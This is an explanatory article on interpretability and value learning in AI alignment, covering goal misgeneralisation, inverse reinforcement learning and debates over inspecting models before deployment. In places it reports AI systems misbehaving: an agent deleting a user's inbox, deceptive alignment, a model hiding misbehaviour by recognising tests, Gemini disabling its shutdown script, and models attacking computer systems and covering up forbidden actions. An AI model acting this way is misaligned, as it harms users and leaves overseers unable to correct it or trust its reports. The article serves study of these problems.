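# Transparency of learned models and the learning of human values: how the two work and how they connect

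## What a trained system has learned, and what people want

Transparency research and value learning both belong to the study of alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend. Transparency is the degree to which people can know what a trained model computes and why. Interpretability is the set of methods for achieving transparency, although *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the degree of understanding itself. Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence, such as their behaviour, their judgements or principles they have written down, so that an AI system can act accordingly.

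A programmer who writes an email filter by hand can read its rules and knows whose idea of important mail they reflect. If the filter is trained instead, the programmer doesn't at first know how it sorts mail or whose idea of important mail it reflects.

### One archived email

Suppose an AI assistant sorts a person's email, leaving some messages in the inbox and archiving the rest. One day it archives a notice that a clinic has moved the person's appointment, and the person misses it. Training may have given the assistant a wrong idea of what the person wants, such as that clinic notices are clutter. Or the assistant may know what the person wants but pursue a different goal, which had led to the same choices until that day. Either problem could lead it to archive the notice, so the person can't tell from this mistake alone which one it has.

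Better evidence about a person would correct an assistant's wrong account of what that person wants, and value learning is the study of how to gather and use such evidence. The same evidence would do little to correct an assistant that pursues something other than what its account describes. Transparency can in principle expose both faults, since the account and the pursuit both depend on numbers inside the system that researchers can examine.

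People already use assistants of this kind, and outsiders find their failures hard to diagnose. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported that Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. In February 2026 it began rapidly deleting her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during "context compaction", when the software compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room. That cause is more mundane than a wrong account or a wrong goal. Yue had also removed the instructions that told the agent to be proactive, but in remarks quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she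 said she might have missed one. A list of deleted messages doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it is consistent with all of them.

### Networks, training and reward

The core of such an assistant is a neural network, a program built from many small units, called neurons, arranged in connected layers. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a new number. Every connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When an email arrives, the software turns its words into numbers, and the layers transform them until the last one gives an output such as "archive". The numbers that the network computes along the way, called activations, change with each email, while the parameters stay the same.

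A training program runs the network on many examples, scores the outputs using a rule called the training objective, and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the score. Developers of today's general-purpose models usually begin with pre-training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as giving a model a broad base of information from a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then refines the model for use, often through reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

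That requires a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or answer a number for how good it is. For chess, the rule can be as short as "one point for a win". For email, the rule is very hard to write down, so developers ask people to judge examples and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the judgements. The part of the system that chooses actions or words is called the policy. In a chatbot, this is the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores what the policy produces, and the training program adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher.

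The clinic notice can now be wrongly archived in two ways. Suppose the developers fitted the reward model to records of which messages the person answered. Hardly anyone answers an automatic notice from a clinic, so the reward model gives it a low number, and the policy that archives it does what its training rewarded. Now suppose the reward model gives the notice a high number, but nearly all the important mail during training came from addresses in the person's contacts. The policy learned to keep mail from known contacts and archive everything else, so it archives the notice when the clinic writes from a new address.

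An engineer could tell these two cases apart by running the notice through the reward model and checking its score. This takes little work, but it requires the reward model to be a separate network, and it happens only after the appointment has been missed. It also doesn't explain why the reward model gives that score, so the engineer still wouldn't know which other messages it misjudges.

### The training objective and the learned goal

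The learned goal is the goal a trained policy actually pursues, which may differ from the objective used to train it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would give the same rewards on those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail altogether. The training rewards are not enough to predict which, because the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data" (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

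*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the point in general terms. Training selects parameters by how well the network scores on the training data, but two settings of the parameters can both score well and still behave differently on new inputs. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. In goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. This can do more harm than a plain breakdown because it can go unnoticed for longer. Users would notice within an hour if an assistant filed mail at random, but one that competently pursues the unintended goal of keeping mail from known contacts may run for months.

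Following earlier work, Shah and colleagues separate three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers wish for, the design objective is the one they actually use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is a problem of outer alignment, or goal misspecification, as when a reward model undervalues clinic notices. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is a problem of inner alignment, as with the policy that favours known contacts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the same system can have both gaps, since developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly even from that goal.

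It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from a faulty reward or from a system learning the wrong goal from a sound one. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who judged its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first. They might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's creators, who guessed that judgements on such questions were noisy, and they left the matter open.

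Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a network to have a goal. Shah and colleagues use a behavioural definition, under which a system has a goal in some setting if it performs well at that goal there, whether or not it has desires or represents the goal internally. Hubinger and colleagues use a structural definition, under which a system optimises for something only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and a neural network might likewise be a set of habits that training selected because they worked. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes a position between these by including both explicit learned reward models and looser representations that play the same role in its definition of internally represented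 goals. Under the structural definition, transparency researchers could correctly find no goal inside a competent system, even though it would have one under the behavioural definition.

A model that has its own goal and understands enough to recognise that it is in training might act as its developers wish so that training does not change that goal. This is usually called deceptive alignment. Behaviour is an especially poor guide in this case because, by definition, the model would act the same during training as a well-behaved one, and any difference between them at that stage would be in their internals.

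### Values, preferences, choices and approval

The other half of the problem is what people want, and the central term, "value", is used loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 research articles on value alignment and found that definitions of it were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They describe values as drivers of individual and shared decisions. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another. A choice is what someone does on a particular occasion, and approval is a person's judgement of a result they have seen.

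A person's values, preferences, choices and approval can differ, even in how they use email. A person may value being a dependable parent and prefer to see the school's messages before newsletters, but choose late at night to open the newsletter with the lurid subject line. The same person may approve of a tidy inbox because they can't see that a message is missing. Training an assistant on approval can therefore reward it for making the inbox look tidy, even when it has hidden a message the person needed. The corresponding fault in chatbots is sycophancy, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when this sacrifices accuracy or safety.

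Choices also mislead because they mix ends with means. Someone who opens every message from a courier company wants the parcel, not the messages. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one small constructed example, that confusing the two can have very bad results. The person in the example rates situations by what they are likely to lead to. A standard method then learns a reward that blends the person's ends with their means, and a policy that maximises this reward serves those ends very badly. Even a slight blend is enough in that example, though one constructed case cannot show how often the problem arises in practice.

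*Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), a talk by the interpretability researcher Been Kim, divides the problem of alignment into a technical question, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative one, which values to encode. Kim adds a difficulty that falls between the two. A machine may have no concept that corresponds to something people care about, and it may have concepts that people lack. She illustrates this with the Korean word *jeong*, which names an attachment that is more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. Explaining it to a foreigner requires a good deal of background on Korean culture. Kim therefore treats interpretability as a means of communication between humans and machines, and so as part of alignment from the beginning.

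### Two problems of inference

Value learning and transparency research both try to infer something hidden, whether people's values from evidence about them or a network's computation from its parameters and activations. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the form of software that a computer runs and that people can barely read. Engineers can work out what a program does from its compiled form alone. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do the same for a network, explaining it by the parts and steps of its computation.

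Both inferences need assumptions. To infer what people want from the emails they open, a value learner must assume something about how wants lead people to open emails, and a different assumption yields different wants from the same record. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many interpretability researchers take for granted that activations encode variables called features, that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms which people can partly understand.

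Identifiability means that the available kind of evidence, given enough of it, could single out one answer. Value learning often lacks it, because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A network's parameters can all be read, but it is hard to know whether a description of the network in human terms is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes. Unfaithful descriptions can look convincing. Kim recalls a 2018 discovery about methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a network supposedly relied. When she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, making its predictions random, the highlighted images looked virtually the same as before.

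The two inferences can also be about the same system. Inverse reinforcement learning is a value learning method that recovers a reward function from behaviour, usually a person's. Hubinger and colleagues define an AI system's behavioural objective as the reward function that a perfect version of this method would recover from the system's behaviour. They distinguish it from the objective that the network uses internally, if it uses one. In the mazes with red doors, the agent's behaviour fits two objectives equally well. To tell which one it has learned, an observer must either wait for a blue door or look inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) compare the shift from studying inputs and outputs to studying internals with psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience.

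The comparison with neuroscience also shows the largest practical difference between the two areas. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, find the same neurons unchanged later, and switch neurons off or set them to chosen values. In one experiment the essay cites, removing certain features from a game-playing agent blinded it to a particular enemy and left its other skills intact. Changing an activation and watching the output is a causal intervention, which tests whether a part affects the behaviour or merely accompanies it. With the email assistant, an engineer could feed in the clinic notice again, change only the activation that seems to stand for "sender is a known contact", and see whether the notice now stays in the inbox.

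Claims about a network can be tested in a way that claims about a person's values mostly cannot, because nobody can remove one of a person's wishes and rerun the same morning. Researchers can ask people questions and vary the situations in which they choose, but people remember the questions and sometimes change their minds because of them. Even a perfect reading of the assistant would reveal only that it keeps mail from known contacts, not whether the person wants it to.

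Transparency research and value learning meet in four places, each with its own question:

1. Can people inspect a learned reward model and find out what it really scores, before a policy learns from it?
2. Can readings of a policy's internals reveal what it pursues, even when its behaviour does not?
3. If a model has already formed a concept of human values from human writing, can developers find that concept and use it?
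4. Can developers use readings of the internals during training without producing a model that merely looks good to the instrument?

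## What the research programmes set out to do

Early value learning researchers assumed that people could build an agent to pursue any goal they gave it, and expected the difficulty to be in stating the goal. Transparency researchers worried more that training would produce a system with a goal that nobody had stated or could see.

### Value learning

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey began with a fault in reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to take over the signal, because it can then collect the highest reward whatever happens to anyone else. Its designers could instead give it a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, but nobody knows how to write one that covers everything people care about. Dewey's alternative was an agent that begins unsure which utility function is right and learns about it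 from what it observes. At each step it takes the action *a* with the highest value of:

sum over *h* of P(*h* | past, *a*) × [ sum over *U* of P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

Here *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(*h* | past, *a*) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a* now. P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given everything the agent observes in that history. Suppose an email assistant of this kind considers asking whether clinic notices matter. In the histories where the person says yes, the probability shifts towards utility functions that favour keeping the notices, so the assistant can keep them. Asking therefore has a higher expected value than guessing, unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh the benefit of the answer.

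Dewey left designers to supply P(*U* | *h*), the rule for what counts as evidence about values, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that rule. If it accepts any "yes" as evidence, however the agent obtained it, the agent may gain by coaxing the person into wanting things that are easy to provide. Dewey's formula does specify what the agent pursues, so nobody needs interpretability to find out, whereas a trained network comes with no such formula.

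In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, considered what evidence a system could learn human values from. He argued that greater intelligence would not solve the problem by itself, since a very capable system could understand exactly what its operators meant and still have no reason to act on it. One option is to train the system on outcomes that people have labelled as good or bad. But the examples may all be alike in some respect that matters, so the system has to notice the ambiguity and ask about it. The system may also come to describe the world in different terms from those of the examples, and then someone must find what the labelled things correspond to in the new description. Soares called this task ontology identification. It requires transparency, because people can't locate a concept in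 a system's description of the world without some way of reading that description.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives developers three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
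3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle matters most for safety. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, while an uncertain one can treat the attempt as evidence that it is doing something the person doesn't want. CHAI researchers formalised this idea in assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to learn.

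Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning* (2015) distinguished two kinds of value learning by how much a system has to learn. An ambitious value learner tries to infer what people want in the long run, well enough to pursue it without them. A narrow one learns the smaller goals people have in the course of their lives, including staying informed and keeping control. For example, an ambitious email assistant would work out what kind of life its user wants and manage the inbox to bring it about. A narrow one would learn that the user wants to keep clinic notices, know what the assistant has archived, and be able to undo the archiving. Christiano thought narrow learning might be enough, because people who keep control can go on working out their deeper values themselves. It is less demanding, but it relies on people being able to notice when the assistant has learned the wrong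 small goal.

DeepMind's programme, which Jan Leike and colleagues set out in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), was closer to present practice. Agents learn by reinforcement learning from a reward model fitted to users' feedback, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues assumed that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people can judge results more easily than they can produce them. For results that are too hard to judge unaided, such as long, technical work, they proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent.

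Leike and colleagues also recognised that a trained agent's revealed objective may differ from the reward model, and called this difference the "reward-result gap". They listed interpretability among the ways to justify trusting an agent, alongside testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. In their programme, interpretability was therefore a check on a system that value learning had produced.

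### MIRI's list of 2016

Two years earlier, Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at MIRI had listed both kinds of problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). One of its eight topics is inductive ambiguity identification, Soares's problem of getting a system to recognise that its training examples leave a question open. Another is informed oversight, which means training a system so that its overseer can accurately judge what it has done.

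An example of the second problem is a system that learns to write stories from a human judge's scores. It might find that plagiarism earns high scores because the judge can't recognise the stolen passages. Taylor and colleagues considered having the system produce, along with each action, information that helps the judge assess it. The system also learns what people want from the scores, so if the judge can't see how it produced a story, the scores will mislead it about what the judge values. Transparency is therefore needed to get good evidence about values, as well as for a final inspection.

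### Circuits, microscopes and mechanistic transparency

Chris Olah and colleagues introduced their circuits programme in *Zoom In* (2020), while most of them worked at OpenAI. They studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They proposed that features in a network connect to form circuits, a view many researchers now take for granted, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In one circuit, a neuron that detects cars takes input from neurons that detect windows and wheels. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so a researcher can read from the weights roughly how the network combines these parts to detect a car. The programme's first aim was scientific, and *Zoom In* compared the work to the start of cell biology, when microscopes first let people see cells.

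Olah also thought this would help with safety. Evan Hubinger, whose work on learned objectives introduced the red-door maze, described Olah's reasons in a 2019 account that Olah called "pretty accurate". According to this account, auditors could find faults before a model's release, and researchers who understood their models could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. People could also give feedback on how a model reached an answer as well as on the answer, which would change the evidence that value learning uses.

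The most distinctive proposal was to use AI as a microscope. Developers would train a model to predict some part of the world, then study its internals to see what it had learned, without letting it act. Olah believed that agents trained by reinforcement learning pose a much wider range of accident risks than models trained only to predict. A model used this way doesn't need to learn human values because it doesn't pursue goals for anyone. Critics pointed out that the training still has to be safe, and that a system that can't act can't do most of what people want from AI.

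Others feared that better understanding would help developers build systems that were more capable but not yet safe. Olah replied that trial and error was so far ahead of principled design that interpretability would considerably improve safety before it sped up capabilities. He expected models that surpass people, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, to have unfamiliar concepts, but hoped that people could still learn them with effort.

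Daniel Filan brought a stricter version of the idea to CHAI, an institution better known for value learning. CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announced his first essay on it that June. A system is mechanistically transparent if people understand the algorithm it runs, and so how it would behave on any input. Most interpretability work at the time tried to explain why a model gave a particular output. By Filan's standard, a small decision tree is transparent, as is a chess program that searches moves and countermoves by a known rule. A human player who explains a move as "getting more aggressive" is intelligible but not mechanistically transparent, because nobody knows the algorithm behind the explanation. A student may learn more about one mistake from the player's remark, but an inspector can learn more from the program's algorithm about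 positions nobody has tried.

In *A Transparency and Interpretability Tech Tree* (2022), Hubinger arranged possible achievements in transparency by difficulty. Best-case transparency reveals some useful facts about a model. Worst-case transparency has to support claims about the whole model, such as that it contains no dangerous goal. Researchers might inspect a finished model or follow how training forms it. The hardest tools to build are those that still work after developers have trained a model against them. Each task becomes harder if the model is deceptive, so Hubinger saw particular value in understanding training well enough to catch deception before it develops, while the model is not yet hiding anything.

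### Filan and Shah on inspection before deployment

In 2020 Filan explained how mechanistic transparency might prevent a catastrophe, and Rohin Shah, who later led the work on goal misgeneralisation, disputed the explanation point by point. Filan wanted developers to be able to check whether any system they had built could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumed they would run such a check if it was simple, and would not deploy a system that failed it, since a catastrophe would hurt them too. He said he had no blueprint for an aligned system.

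Filan argued that developers can't simulate every situation a powerful system will meet, partly because the system's own actions help to determine those situations and partly because other people will change their behaviour to exploit it. Some inputs can't appear in training at all, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody could factorise in 2020. A system with a hidden goal could behave well until it saw those factors, and take them as a sign that training was over. Shah broadly agreed, but thought that adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs on which the first one fails, might give enough assurance. Filan replied that a good enough adversary would itself need to see much of the first system's workings.

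The check also has to come before the system can do harm, because nobody could learn from an extinction after it happened. Shah accepted this but found the line between training and deployment unclear. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained mostly in simulation, then played increasingly strong human teams, and finally played against anyone on the internet. Filan said he meant the moment before a system controls anything that could cause a catastrophe, and he left it to others to determine when that is.

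Inspectors need to know what to look for when they run the check, so Filan's programme needs a theory of agents and their preferences. He asked for structural definitions, which refer to facts that people can find in a system before it runs. Defining an agent as anything whose behaviour an observer can best predict by assuming that it pursues a goal would not help, because the definition depends on the observer and applying it means watching the system run, by which time it may be dangerous. Filan compared the definition he wanted to a thermometer, which lets people measure temperature without working through the theory of heat. He admitted that nobody had yet managed to define "belief" or "optimisation" in this way. Shah objected that existing theories describe ideal agents, while training may produce agents of any sort. Filan thought a theory of very good agents would be enough, because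 developers could discard the others.

They disagreed most about cost. Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years on understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it takes to train such a network. He allowed that including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten. He also expected the difficulty of understanding networks to grow faster than their size, because people may not recognise the parts a network divides into, and because the concepts of superhuman systems will be unfamiliar. Even if the difficulty only kept pace with size, he guessed that a system people understood would cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, which few developers would pay.

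Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too much, but he expected later efforts to take less work because the first had taught researchers what to look for. He also pointed out that training compute grows faster than network size. According to the scaling laws of the time, a language model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls as *C*^−0.05 when only the training compute *C* limits it, and as *N*^−0.08 when only the number of parameters *N* does. Setting the two equal gives *C* proportional to *N*^1.6. The effort spent on understanding a network could then grow somewhat faster than the network itself without taking a larger share of the budget. Filan was unsure that the two expressions could be set equal, though Shah found the estimate reasonable. The estimate covers only how the ratio of understanding effort to training compute changes with size, not how high that ratio is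 to begin with.

Filan hoped to reduce the initial effort of making networks transparent by adding a term to the training objective that rewards them for being easy to understand. Another researcher, Wei Dai, had guessed that a human-level system trained only for capability would look like "spaghetti code", with too many interacting parts for any team to follow. Filan replied that few people had tried to prevent this. He suspected that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, but conceded that his academic training might have biased him.

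Shah concluded that developers should solve an easier problem than judging an arbitrary network. Laws might forbid dangerous systems, standard tests might catch them, or researchers might build aligned ones by methods such as value learning. He found each of these more plausible than developers understanding a dangerous system, detecting the danger and holding the system back. He still wanted more people to work on transparency, since it would make several of the other routes more effective. Filan imagined that somebody would first find a theory of how to build aligned AI, and that transparency would then show whether they had succeeded. His plan therefore needed value learning, or something like it, as much as Shah's did. They still disagreed about whether inspection could ever be easy and complete enough to decide whether to release a system.

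### The change of aims in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the largest transparency groups, moved towards Shah's position. The team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It thanked Shah, by then a colleague, for "being right about many of these points well before we were".

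The team's first reason was that models had become more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour such as scheming and recognising when they were being tested. The second was that ambitious work had made disappointing progress. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, and they sometimes compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes the results of causal interventions harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split activations into separate features, still left sizeable errors. Most techniques also worked poorly on large models that use tools and reason at length.

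Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) argues for this approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, citing Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team showed that the 0% figure was wrong even though they understood very little of the network. The 8% figure deserves less confidence, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Nanda's team at DeepMind considers ruling them out a central difficulty.

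Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's reasoning and change the prompt, without examining its internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. At least in that setting, confusion about the instructions explained what had looked like a learned goal of avoiding shutdown.

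Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that planning for a payoff within ten years steers people away from major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepted that he might be right and said its own members disagreed about it. It wanted some researchers to continue with open-ended work, but thought that too many already preferred it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a newer piece by Cammarata, also supports the ambitious aim, arguing that networks are far more legible than the field had come to believe.

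Anthropic's interpretability team kept the ambitious aim for longer. Its January 2024 plans, published in *Circuits Updates* (2024), relied on recent results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. In the same update, the team acknowledged that, to its knowledge, nobody could yet explain mechanistically how even a very simple network with one hidden layer recognises handwritten digits.

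On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favoured research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He was responding more to demand for interpretability than to disappointment with it. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Models were also becoming harder to monitor from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The DeepMind team had been able to explain Gemini's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, but that method becomes less dependable as models do more of their reasoning internally.

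These aims are more modest than Filan's. Finding why one model behaved badly is useful even if the team understands little else about the model, whereas Filan's filter requires grounds for believing that no dangerous goal is present. The DeepMind team reports that AI agents now carry out some investigations of model internals, which weakens a cost estimate that Shah based on researchers' salaries. But Filan would allow a machine learning system to do the inspecting only if people had already made that system transparent and verified it.

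The new priorities also bring transparency research closer to value learning. Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment, as well as to catch misbehaviour. For a model trained on human judgements, that means finding out what the model learned from them and whether this matches what the judges meant.

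## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Dewey's formula needed a rule for what counts as evidence about a person's values, and he left designers to find one. Inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour, offers one by treating a person's choices as evidence of the rewards they are pursuing.

### From choices to rewards

The program needs a description of the person's situation, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also needs a record of what the person did and a model of how people choose. The program then looks for reward functions that would produce the recorded behaviour under this model.

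Most models of choice refer to the value of an action, which counts what the action leads to as well as its immediate reward:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average over *s′* of [ R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × (highest Q available in *s′*) ]

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s′* is the state that follows. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Opening a dull message from a courier can have a high value by this definition, because it leads to a parcel.

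*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the person always takes the action with the highest value, and works out all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best one. For a reward function to qualify, the person's action in every state must lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those that any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes no action better than another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function that fits the policy and also has other desirable properties, such as making the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The person's behaviour does not show that the reward function chosen this way is the right one.

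### A choice rule that allows mistakes

People don't always take the best action, so most later methods use a softer rule:

P(*a*) is proportional to exp(β × value of *a*)

β describes how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they nearly always take the best option. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, and they normally assume β is positive.

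Suppose that on 100 evenings a person finds a newsletter and a message from the school in their inbox, and opens the newsletter first on 88 of them. Under the rule, the odds of choosing the newsletter are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the newsletter's value minus the school message's value. Odds of 88 to 12 are about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so β times the gap is about 2. What this implies about the person depends on β:

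| Assumed β | Inferred gap | What the person prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | the newsletter |
| 2 | about 1 | the newsletter, by less |
| −1 | about −2 | the school's message |

A person with β = −1 systematically chooses the worse option. This fits someone who cares about being a dependable parent but puts off the school's messages when tired. All three rows predict the same 88%, so another thousand evenings of the same choice would not help distinguish them.

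Confusing β = 1 with β = 2 is usually harmless, because it multiplies every value by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The scale matters only when the assistant has to weigh these values against something measured separately, such as another family member's wishes. Confusing 1 with −1 reverses the ranking, so the assistant would put the wrong message at the top.

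### Probabilities over rewards, and over routes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the choice rule to give every candidate reward function a probability instead of picking one. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of each reward function before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice under that reward function:

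P(R | choices) is proportional to P(R) × product over the choices of P(*a* | *s*, R)

The prior makes assumptions explicit. For example, if most states probably don't matter to the person, the prior can favour rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the person chooses perfectly and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to taking the most probable reward function under a prior of this kind. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method came considerably closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's.

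They also proved that a system unsure of the reward should follow the policy that is best for the average of the candidate rewards. An assistant that thought β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, and had no prior view about the newsletter, would average gaps of 2 and −2 to zero, so it would have no reason to put either message first, however many evenings had passed.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a version that applies the exponential rule to whole sequences of actions. It describes each sequence by features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns in a drive, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' actual routes. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further preference among routes.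 A route's probability is then proportional to exp(its total reward).

The maximum-entropy model and the step-by-step rule give different probabilities when some routes share a beginning. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The step-by-step rule splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the route that starts with a different turn gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

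Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step rule and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

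These figures measure how well the method predicts routes, but they don't establish what the drivers cared about. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the drivers' average features earns as much reward as they do, whatever the true weights are. Matching the features is therefore enough to imitate the drivers, but an assistant that has to act for them in a situation they have never faced needs the correct weights.

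### Planners and rewards

The negative β in the inbox example is a simple case of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (*p*, R). R is the person's reward function, and *p* is their planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p*(R) = π.

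Every reward function belongs to some pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's policy π, because for any reward there is a planner that produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so collecting more behaviour would not help. They connect this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

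Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a pair, and found that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces π.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
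- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for each action they take and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof starts with any pair that fits. A program can obtain π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few extra instructions, and a few more turn π into any of the absurd pairs. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits, so a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. This holds only for a programming language in which these steps are short, since a language built for the purpose could make any chosen pair look simple.

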